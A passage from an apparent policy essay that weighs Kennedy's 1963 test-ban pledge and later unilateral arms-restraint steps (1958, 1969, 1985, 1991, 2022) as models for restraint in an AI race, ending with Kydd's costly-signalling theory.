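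Moscow gave the speech unusual publicity. Murrow (1963), in *129. Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, reported to Kennedy that week that the newspaper *Izvestia* had printed it in full. PBS NewsHour's *Cold War Turning Point* (2013) reports that *Pravda* also printed the full text and that the Soviet authorities let the Voice of America broadcast the speech without jamming. On 20 June, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to set up the hot line, a direct link between the two capitals for use in a crisis.

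On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said that because the Western powers were obstructing a ban on all tests, the Soviet government was willing to ban those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. This offer determined the scope of the treaty. Burr and Montford write that he had rejected such a limited agreement out of hand until late spring. American officials had not expected much from the Moscow mission. They gave the partial ban much more serious attention after Khrushchev's offer, according to an internal history of these weeks published as the U.S. State Department's *220. Memorandum for the Record, August 21*.

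The talks opened on 15 July. Khrushchev at once withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections, which ended any hope of a complete ban. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing and turned to a partial ban. Two days later, the Americans gave up a clause that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviet side accepted a clause on withdrawal from the treaty. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but did not make the treaty depend on it. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The US Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

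### Etzioni's case and the diplomatic papers

In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", Etzioni argued that these months had been a trial of GRIT and that it had succeeded for as long as Washington kept it going. A retelling in Clinton St. Quarterly lists three Soviet responses before the treaty: a halt to the production of strategic bombers, a decision not to test in the atmosphere during the negotiations, and the hot line.

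Khrushchev ordered the halt in bomber production five days after the speech, so the timing is consistent with a response to it. But other governments had no quick way to confirm the halt, and it seems to have made little impression in Washington. Glenn Seaborg chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American nuclear weapons tests. His *Office Diary* (Seaborg, 1963) summarises a White House meeting on 21 June at which Kennedy and his advisers prepared for the Moscow talks. His notes cover inspections, clandestine testing, China and the allies, but don't mention bombers.

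Seaborg did point to a different Soviet move. The day before, at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, Soviet delegates had dropped their strong opposition to safeguards on nuclear power reactors and voted for them. Seaborg called the vote very significant, though he did not connect it with the speech. It may be a better example of reciprocation than the bombers, because it was public and reversed a known position.

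The Soviet decision not to test is harder to confirm. According to the U.S. State Department's *295. Editorial Note*, Washington told its ambassador in Paris on 14 June of "disturbing indications" that a new Soviet series was about to begin. A week later, Kennedy (1963) reported evidence of a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, in *188. Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21*. He thought it increasingly probable that Khrushchev had ordered small tests in the atmosphere. If he was right, the Soviet Union was already testing in secret less than two weeks after the speech. But neither he nor Macmillan was certain, and no large Soviet series followed.

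Kennedy hesitated between two responses to the small Soviet tests. He could issue a mild public statement that tacitly accepted them as a counterpart to American underground tests, or he could quietly offer to postpone some underground tests if Khrushchev postponed the Soviet ones. Macmillan, in *189. Message from Macmillan to President Kennedy, June 22*, preferred to say nothing for now and perhaps let the envoys raise the matter in Moscow. He sensed that Khrushchev was wavering and feared that a private message might push him the wrong way. Macmillan's advice to wait fit Osgood's rule of persistence.

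The hot line is the weakest of the three examples. Kennedy called it a "proposed arrangement" in his speech, so the two governments were already discussing it. The speech may have sped up the agreement, but it did not prompt the idea.

Writers also disagree about whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn writes in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Both could be right, since Kennedy may have read the book without telling Bundy. The source of the idea matters little to whether the step worked, because Khrushchev could respond to the gesture without knowing it. But if Bundy was right about Kennedy's plans, the episode tested only the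 first half of Osgood's strategy, because Kennedy had no larger steps ready.

This may help to explain why the thaw stalled in the autumn. Etzioni thought the administration worried about public hopes running too high, that West Germany and other allies objected, and that Kennedy did not want more accommodations with an election year approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, to which Washington had to respond. Bunn thinks Etzioni ended his account too early. According to Bunn, the two sides went on under President Johnson to make reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and in troops in Central Europe.

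### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted roughly what he had refused in August 1962. Kennedy's speech on 10 June may help explain why, but it played no part in arranging the talks. According to Hansard, Macmillan told the House of Commons on 18 June that the mission to Moscow resulted from his and Kennedy's recent correspondence with Khrushchev. The envoys would presumably still have gone if Kennedy had not given the speech.

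The missile crisis frightened both leaders and made them want an agreement. It may have been necessary for the treaty but not sufficient, since it does not explain the timing. For the seven months between the crisis and the speech, they kept arguing about inspections, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a ban that required no inspections.

The Soviet breach with China fits the dates better. The U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note* reproduces a cable Harriman sent three days into the talks, explaining why he thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty at that moment. He thought Khrushchev's first concern was his fight with the Chinese communists for influence over the communist movement abroad. China would not sign, so if most other countries did, it would be almost alone in defending tests that people in poorer countries hated. While Harriman was in Moscow, Chinese and Soviet delegations were holding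 their own talks there, and Deng Xiaoping was attacking the Soviet position on one issue after another.

Harriman was guessing at Soviet motives, and one piece of evidence fits his explanation less well. Kennedy had told him to explore joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest and argued that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. Khrushchev may have wanted to isolate China politically without helping the Americans to disarm it. The treaty also widened the Sino-Soviet quarrel, so the negotiations caused some of that summer's hostility. Still, Khrushchev had less reason to protect China's freedom to test once he was in open dispute with Beijing.

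Khrushchev had another reason to give up on a complete ban, which was that he regarded inspectors as spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how relatively weak the Soviet Union was. A ban that exempted underground tests gave him an agreement without admitting inspectors.

There may have been a private inducement too. The internal American history says that Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had evidently discussed a partial ban with the Soviet ambassador. One argument for it was that the two governments could tacitly agree that the United States would hold back its underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. The writer had one record that Thompson had already told the Soviet side this, and another that the Americans could tell them. If Thompson did tell them, the offer was probably worth more to Soviet planners than Kennedy's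 public pledge.

### A cheap promise that others could check

The United States gave up very little by making the pledge, since it had no atmospheric test series under way and wouldn't be ready for another until the summer of 1964. According to the internal history, officials expected the Soviet Union to start a series soon, and Kennedy made the statement partly for that reason. The Soviet Union would then take the blame for resuming, and the United States would be free to follow. Even if the Soviet Union didn't test, the United States would lose nothing for about a year. Kennedy had also cancelled three small detonations in Nevada in May, including one at ground level, to avoid disturbing the negotiations.

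Kennedy faced more political trouble at home, where Craig Hosmer, a Republican member of Congress, accused him of a "soft policy" and of going "hat in hand to Moscow", as The Press reported in *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963). But he had some support in the Senate, where more than 30 members of both parties had just sponsored a similar pledge. Humphrey (1963) explained in *Minnesota Radio Tape of May 28, 1963* that their resolution would have the United States offer a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States would still stop such tests until the Soviet Union held one.

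Humphrey also explained why the resolution left out underground tests. Instruments that the United States already had around the world could readily detect explosions in the air and the sea. Other governments could detect them too, so the Soviet Union did not have to trust Kennedy's word or send anyone to Nevada to check it. Such monitoring worked much better for large explosions than for small ones, as the suspicious events at Semipalatinsk illustrated. But it was good enough to detect a major test series, which was what each side feared from the other.

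Kennedy could also withdraw the pledge without consulting anyone. His condition referred to "other states", so the United States would be free to test again as soon as another country did. Leaving the treaty would take longer. Officials discussing its withdrawal clause in July were considering 60 to 90 days' notice, according to the U.S. State Department's *337. Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

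Even when free to test, the United States would need time to prepare, and the administration worked to shorten that delay. The U.S. State Department's *187. Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) records that, eight days after the speech, officials agreed to continue preparing quietly for atmospheric tests overseas. Their cover story for the construction at Johnston Island in the Pacific was that the navy was improving its airfield. On 21 June, Seaborg spent the morning discussing which devices to explode in the 1964 series. These preparations did not break the pledge, which covered only tests, but Soviet officials who found out might well have doubted Kennedy's good faith.

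At the same meeting, officials also went beyond the pledge by tentatively agreeing to schedule no underground explosion of 50 kilotons or more before 1 September, because the Soviet Union would probably notice one and react. They did not announce this restraint, so the Soviet side could see only that no large explosion had taken place and had to guess why.

### What the pledge and the treaty left out

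Neither the pledge nor the treaty stopped the superpowers from developing nuclear weapons. Underground testing was more expensive than testing in the open air, but it soon became routine. The Soviet Union had reason to dislike this outcome because, according to Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, it expected the United States and Britain to have a technical advantage in underground tests.

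The American military made sure that these tests would continue. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the United States could be superior in nuclear weapons only if it tested energetically in every environment. The treaty would have failed in the Senate if they had opposed it, and they accepted it on condition that the White House met their demands on further testing and improved its means of monitoring other countries. In August, the month of the signing, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests. According to the internal history, the Soviet Union must have regarded these safeguards as "a low blow", especially if Thompson had offered an understanding on underground tests. The history suggests that this could explain any Soviet reluctance to take the next step.

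France and China, the two other countries that most wanted to test, stayed outside the treaty. After the speech, according to Murrow, French newspapers complained that Kennedy and Khrushchev were trying to "slam the door of the nuclear club". France went on to hold 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980. Kennedy had wanted a test ban above all to curb the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China.

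Under the treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped contaminating the air, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. Richard Rhodes, a nuclear weapons historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of the bomb by making tests much more expensive.

### How much credit the announcement deserves

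Kennedy's announcement did not produce the talks, which the three leaders had already arranged, or the treaty's text, most of which dated from the previous August. It most plausibly made a difference in the five weeks between the speech and the opening of the talks, when American officials expected a new Soviet test series. If the Soviets had tested, Kennedy would have been under pressure to respond publicly, and Harriman might have arrived in Moscow in the middle of another round of tests. The pledge gave Khrushchev a reason to hold back, because he would otherwise have been the first to resume testing.

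Khrushchev's words are the best evidence that the speech moved him. On 26 July, he told Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note*. But the negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, so he had every reason to be gracious. He was also praising the whole speech, and the pledge took up a few sentences of it. He might have liked a speech with the same tone and no pledge nearly as much. The pledge alone might have looked like a manoeuvre by a country that had just finished testing.

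An earlier negotiation suggests that the outcome depended heavily on the interests of both sides. In the spring of 1955, the two superpowers were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* uses declassified American papers to show that they failed because the United States did not want an agreement at the time. In 1963, both governments wanted one and had a draft that avoided their worst disagreement.

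Kennedy's announcement probably made the treaty somewhat more likely and perhaps brought it forward, but there would probably have been a good chance of a partial ban without it. Khrushchev's decision to drop his demand for a complete ban mattered more, and his quarrel with China and dislike of inspectors explain that decision at least as well as the speech does. Etzioni was right that a public, conditional step could improve relations between two hostile states, but he had a weaker case for treating what followed as mainly a response to Kennedy's step.

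## What happened when other governments stopped first?

President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a conditional halt to nuclear testing almost five years before Kennedy did, and later leaders took similar steps with biological weapons, nuclear arsenals and anti-satellite missiles. The responses ranged from matching measures within eight days to refusal. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) compare three of these cases in detail. They warn that three examples, all American or Soviet, can suggest hypotheses but don't support general conclusions.

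### The testing halt of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union made the first offer of 1958, announcing in the spring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, and it said it might resume if the United States went ahead with a series that Washington had announced long before. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the Soviet Union had put the promise in bold headlines and the condition in small type.

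Eisenhower made his own offer on 22 August, after Soviet and Western experts meeting in Geneva agreed that it was technically possible to supervise a test ban. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (Eisenhower, 1958), he promised that the United States would suspend testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He was also willing to renew the suspension each year as part of an agreement, provided that an inspection system was working.

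The negotiations opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union went on testing. Eisenhower made this public a week later in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). Under his offer, he could have resumed American tests. The halt still took effect before the end of the year, and it lasted until the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in 1961.

The United States risked little by stopping, because it could resume testing whenever it chose, but so could the Soviet Union. American monitoring detected the Soviet tests of November 1958 within days, but it couldn't show whether Soviet leaders intended to keep to the halt.

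The collapse also damaged later offers. More than 20 years afterward, many officials in the Reagan administration still remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again", according to Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow whom Bidgood and Revill quote.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, confine its research to defences such as immunisation, and dispose of its stocks. He supported a British draft treaty and hoped that other nations would follow, but he attached no conditions. He renounced toxins as well in February 1970, after members of Congress noticed that he had left them out.

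Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe the programme Nixon ended as an advanced capability with its own research laboratory and open-air testing site. But the military had only a limited stock of agents and few means of delivering them. The president's science advisers considered the weapons slow, unreliable, unpredictable and hard to store. The United States also kept its chemical and nuclear weapons, so it could still deter an attack.

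Nixon had political reasons to act too. Critics at home and abroad condemned his government for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. According to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the announcement was also meant to help win Senate approval for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests a further motive for Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, so Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that germ weapons had little military use. Secret American field trials had shown the opposite. A government that announces AI acceleration would be telling its rival that the technology works, which is a much less convenient message.

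Nixon did not discuss the decision with Moscow in advance, but his government tried to prove that it was carrying out the decision. From July 1971, it destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities to other uses, with wide press coverage. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. These steps may have made little difference to Soviet generals. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for American studies, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did.

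Soviet diplomats were more responsive. Moscow had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but by August 1970 American officials saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union submitted a draft by March 1971, and the two governments put forward identical texts that August. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, nearly two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. The convention was much weaker than the British draft, and both governments seem to have valued it mainly as a step toward agreements on nuclear weapons.

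The Soviet Union then violated the convention on a large scale. Its offensive programme, which began in the 1920s, stayed active until at least 1992, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. If Rogov was right, some Soviet officers may have thought they were only keeping up with a hidden American programme. Nixon's step led to a treaty but didn't stop the Soviet work. The United States could accept this because it had already decided it didn't need biological weapons to deter an attack.

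### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985 to 1987

In July 1985, four months after taking office, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear testing from 6 August. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. Gorbachev extended it four times and ended it only after an American test in February 1987. During those 19 months, the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

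President Reagan thought the Soviet Union gave up nothing by halting its tests. He told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that the United States could not catch up if it stopped too. Eisenhower had made a similar complaint in 1958. Some American officials believed the Soviet Union had conducted unusually many tests just before the halt.

The two countries were also at different stages of their weapons programmes. Soviet modernisation had slowed by 1985, while the United States was building new bombers, missiles and submarine-launched cruise missiles. It was also working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles, and some of that research required nuclear tests. American officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold the initiative back. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives this suspicion some support,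 because it explains how limits on testing could reduce American advantages in directed-energy weapons.

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made matters worse. He wrote to Reagan only a day before he told the world. Matlock said that Soviet leaders typically did this when they expected no agreement. But the Americans were just as eager for publicity. They rushed to invite Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada so that they could announce the invitation before Gorbachev spoke. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction.

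To address American concerns about cheating, Gorbachev later offered to allow inspections at Soviet test sites if the United States joined the moratorium (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*). The White House welcomed the inspections but rejected the condition. When he extended the moratorium in August 1986, a State Department spokesman raised an objection that better verification could not have overcome, saying that a halt to testing was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*).

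FBIS Trends (1986), a US government bulletin on foreign media, judged that Gorbachev had designed the August extension primarily to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

### Did the moratorium fail?

Those who call the Soviet testing moratorium a failure can point out that the United States never joined it and that the two governments agreed to no new limits on testing while it lasted. Later progress was largely on Reagan's terms. In September 1984, before Gorbachev took office, Reagan had proposed that the two countries exchange visits to their test sites. He also wanted better ways to verify two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. American and Soviet experts discussed testing six times between July 1986 and July 1987, the two sides carried out a joint verification experiment in 1988, and they ratified both treaties in 1990.

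When Gorbachev renewed the moratorium in January 1986, he also proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that after the Reagan administration failed to respond positively, Moscow salvaged only the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles from the plan.

Other scholars think the moratorium helped make later agreements possible. Bidgood and Revill cite Alan Collins, who argues that Soviet persistence despite American refusals began to reduce Western distrust. Goldstein and Freeman found that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration. The National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, reports that many American officials derided the abolition plan as propaganda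 but Reagan welcomed it. It also reports that the debates the plan set off helped produce the Reykjavik summit.

Tong Zhao, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, gives Washington some of the credit. He thinks the Reagan administration was right to propose joint work on verification instead of simply saying no, because this work made it possible to ratify the two treaties. An initiator might therefore gain something from a rival who rejects its offer but makes a counteroffer.

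Gorbachev had more success when he announced a new one-year moratorium in October 1991. According to Frank von Hippel, a physicist cited by Bidgood and Revill, this prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill for a one-year halt, which became law in October 1992. The United States has not resumed testing since. By then, the Cold War had ended and the United States had largely completed its military build-up, so it had much less reason to refuse, though Gorbachev's defenders could say that his earlier persistence had finally paid off.

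The first moratorium failed to make the United States stop testing. It probably helped to improve relations, though nobody can separate its effect from that of Gorbachev's many other concessions. Even if it did help, the main results took three to five years. The Soviet Union could wait that long because it already had thousands of warheads, but a country that led in AI by seven months could not.

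### The nuclear initiatives of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He said he would do all this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he also listed matching steps for it to take.

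Bush acted quickly because he worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. In August, hardliners had detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup, and the Soviet Union was breaking apart. A treaty would have taken too long, since the previous one, on strategic weapons, had taken about a decade to negotiate.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads. He also took heavy bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert, and invited the United States to make further cuts. On 28 January 1992, Bush announced a second round of measures, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest reduction in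 so short a time. Some of that reduction may have had other causes, since the period begins before Bush's speech.

Bush handled his announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person on the morning of the televised speech, and Bush telephoned him later that day. Bush also spoke to Yeltsin and allied leaders before the speech. Gorbachev still had to persuade senior officials who doubted the American offer was genuine.

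Some of the measures were easy to see. Koch's 2012 book describes how crews taxied bombers away from their alert areas at 11 American bases, and within a day the country had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. But neither government could check what the other did with warheads in storage, and Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the commitments were not legally binding and that no one could verify them. The Soviet Union and Russia did not take up every measure that Bush suggested, and there is still no treaty limiting tactical nuclear weapons.

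Both governments gave up large numbers of weapons that they no longer much wanted. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The United States had just shown in the Gulf War what its conventional precision weapons could do. Bush also faced a federal deficit of $200 billion, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save his government about 11 billion roubles. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for responding positively closely matched Washington's.

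Bush may not have moved first. According to the National Security Archive, his initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, so Gorbachev's quick reply was partly an acceptance of his own ideas.

Bidgood treats Bush's approach as an example of GRIT, and it follows most of Osgood's rules. Bush announced his steps, invited a response, promised to act regardless, and took further steps once Gorbachev had answered. But Osgood designed the strategy for two governments that distrusted each other deeply. By 1991, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and Washington and Moscow had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The case shows how quickly unilateral steps can work between governments that are already cooperating, but it provides little evidence about whether such steps can start that cooperation.

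### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test created more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the seven people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from Earth to hit a satellite.

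The United States gave up little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because it had not run one since 2008. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* explains that these missiles have limited military value because everyone can tell who fired one and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) agrees. Under the pledge, the United States can still develop the missiles and use them in a war. *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* calls the pledge "very narrow" because there are many other ways to attack a satellite.

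Any country that tracks objects in orbit could detect a violation. China's 2007 anti-satellite test produced more than 3,500 pieces of trackable debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later. In total, 2,773 pieces of catalogued debris from anti-satellite tests remain in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*.

Canada joined the pledge in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 other countries had joined. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained, according to SpaceNews.

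The response was weaker than the number of participants suggests. Thirty-seven countries joined, but none of them had ever carried out such a test. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have, and the other three did not join. The 37 may have helped to establish a norm, which 54 space companies have also supported, but they did not include the rivals whose restraint the United States most wanted.

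Russia and China want a treaty that bans weapons in orbit, which would restrict American plans for missile interceptors in space. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the American pledge restrains a kind of test that Russia and China have carried out, but requires the United States to give up little. It concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it has little to lose. Zhao argues that the source of the idea mattered too, because Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible proposal more strongly if it comes from Washington. He suggests that the United States let countries outside the rivalry take the lead.

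American support for the pledge has also weakened. In July 2026, the United States presented seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space to a UN working group and left the pledge out. Congress has never made the pledge law, so any administration can drop it. In 1985, Congress had gone further and barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union conducted none. A year later, Reagan threatened to veto a bill that would have kept the ban.

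Meanwhile, the competition has moved to weapons the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026, the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, as CNA reported in *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). In December, an American admiral said China had tested a space-based weapon for missile defence and had tried to conceal it, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). The superpowers made a similar shift after 1963, when they moved their nuclear tests underground.

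### Why some rivals answered

The table compares the five cases. The third column shows what the rival could observe for itself, and the fourth shows how easily the initiator could resume its earlier behaviour.

| Step | Cost to the initiator | Visibility | Reversibility | Answer from the main rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American testing halt, 1958 | A year without tests | High for large explosions, lower for small underground ones | Easy | Soviet halt before the end of the year | Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961 |
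| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low, as the weapons had doubtful military value | Partial: closed sites were visible, secret research was not | Slow once the stocks were destroyed | Soviet draft treaty within 16 months | Convention in 1972, but a secret Soviet programme until at least 1992 |
| Soviet testing halt, 1985 | 19 months without tests, after a burst of testing | High for large explosions, lower for small ones | Easy | No halt, but an offer to work on verification | Halt ended in 1987; two older treaties ratified in 1990 |
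| American nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Many weapons, most of them no longer wanted | High for bombers, low for stored warheads | Easy for alert levels, slow for destroyed warheads | Soviet package after eight days | Deep cuts, but no treaty on tactical weapons |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low, with no such test since 2008 | High, because of debris | Easy | Russia and China refused | 37 other countries joined by January 2025 |

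The clearest difference is what the rival wanted for itself. In 1991, the Soviet Union had finished modernising its forces and needed to save money, so Bush's requests suited it. In 1985, Gorbachev asked the United States to stop testing while it was building up its forces. In 2022, the United States asked Russia and China to give up a type of test they had used, while it kept the space programmes that worried them. Khrushchev's reasons for accepting a partial test ban in 1963 fit this pattern.

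Bidgood and Revill draw the related conclusion that unilateral steps may be more viable once the development of a weapon has levelled off. This is discouraging for AI, where both the United States and China are still building as fast as they can. They also think that a fair amount of trust must already exist for the other side to read a gesture correctly. The cases cannot show which of these conditions matters more, because in 1991 relations were good and both build-ups were over, while neither was true in 1985 or 2022.

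How much a government gave up does not by itself explain how its rivals responded. Nixon and Harris both gave up something of little value, and Nixon got a treaty, but the rivals who mattered turned Harris down. When relations are bad, though, a step that gives up little is easy to dismiss, as Reagan dismissed Gorbachev's.

Visibility doesn't explain them either, since Russia and China refused the anti-satellite pledge, which is the easiest of the five to monitor. Visibility seems to have mattered more for whether the rival kept its promise. The United States detected Soviet nuclear tests in 1958 within days, whereas the Soviet biological programme ran in secret for about 20 years after the convention. A government should therefore not count a promise it can't check as a full answer.

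Steps that were hard to reverse worked better. Nixon and Bush destroyed weapons, and both received a substantial response. Of the three promises that a government could drop at will, one held for nearly three years and the rival powers never matched the other two. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want reciprocation to choose costly measures that are hard to reverse. That advice conflicts with the AI proposal, in which the leader wants to be able to resume if the rival doesn't respond. The pattern may be partly an illusion, because governments usually destroy weapons only when they have stopped wanting them.

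Discussing a step privately with the rival before announcing it may also help. Bidgood and Revill recommend this so that the step looks less like propaganda. The contrast between 1985 and 1991 supports this advice, although Nixon gave Moscow no notice and still got an answer. An American president would give up almost nothing by briefing Chinese leaders a few days before a public statement on AI.

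### The cases that nobody remembers

A success rate calculated from these five cases would be meaningless because they are not a random sample. Historians pay more attention to a unilateral step if a treaty follows it, so a list of well-known examples probably contains too many successes. Leaders also tend to take such steps when they have little to lose or expect a good response, and the table omits the occasions when they decided against them.

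Less famous examples offer mixed evidence. In February 2019, a day after the United States announced it was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. It later offered inspections. The United States, which accused Russia of already breaking the treaty, showed no interest in discussing the idea until early 2022. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, who describes the episode in Bidgood and Revill's study, believes the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but acknowledges that Russia may simply have lacked the capacity to build the missiles.

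India and Pakistan have done better with less publicity. Each declared a moratorium on nuclear tests after 1998, and both moratoriums have lasted through repeated crises without a treaty or agreed inspections. Rabia Akhtar, another contributor to the study, argues that such steps may never lead to a formal agreement but can still gain time and make a rival more predictable. Both countries have continued to modernise their nuclear forces.

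None of the five main cases involved a leading country that limited a technology it badly wanted while its rival was catching up. Eisenhower came closest, since nuclear testing mattered a great deal to both superpowers in 1958. The Soviet Union responded within months, but it could reverse its decision at any time.

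## What does restraint tell a rival that a warning alone does not?

A rival government that receives the statement has to judge whether the sender would keep to mutual limits, and how much the rival could gain by racing while the sender holds back. Restraint mainly affects how sincere the sender seems. How much the rival expects to gain by racing depends mainly on what the sender discloses, and a badly chosen disclosure can undo what the restraint achieves.

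### Why a signal has to cost something

A costly signal is an act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating. A government that plans to race can issue a warning as easily as one that plans to stop. Cutting an army is more convincing, because a state planning an invasion would need those troops. The sacrifice must be greater for an insincere sender than for a sincere one. If both would accept it equally readily, the rival learns nothing from it, however large it is.

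The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this idea. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), his central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020) describe his model as a game between two states, each of which may be benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. For a hostile state, those two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets nothing if both defect, and loses a point if it cooperates while the other defects. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other being benign.

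The states play twice, and the first round can have smaller stakes than the second. Suppose that only benign states cooperate in the first round. A hostile state could pretend to be benign by cooperating too. It would lose one point in that round whatever the other state did, but could gain two in the second by exploiting a benign partner. Pretending is worthwhile if the first-round stakes are small, but if they are very large, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. Between these extremes, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so each state can tell which kind the other is. Kydd showed that this middle range exists however little the two states trust each other at the start.

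The range can be very narrow, though. With these payoffs and trust of one third, the first-round stakes must lie between two thirds of the second-round stakes and double those stakes. With trust of 10%, they must lie between 20% and 25% of the second-round stakes. A government planning an opening step doesn't know exactly how much its rival trusts it, so it could easily choose a step that is too small to convince the rival or too dangerous to take.

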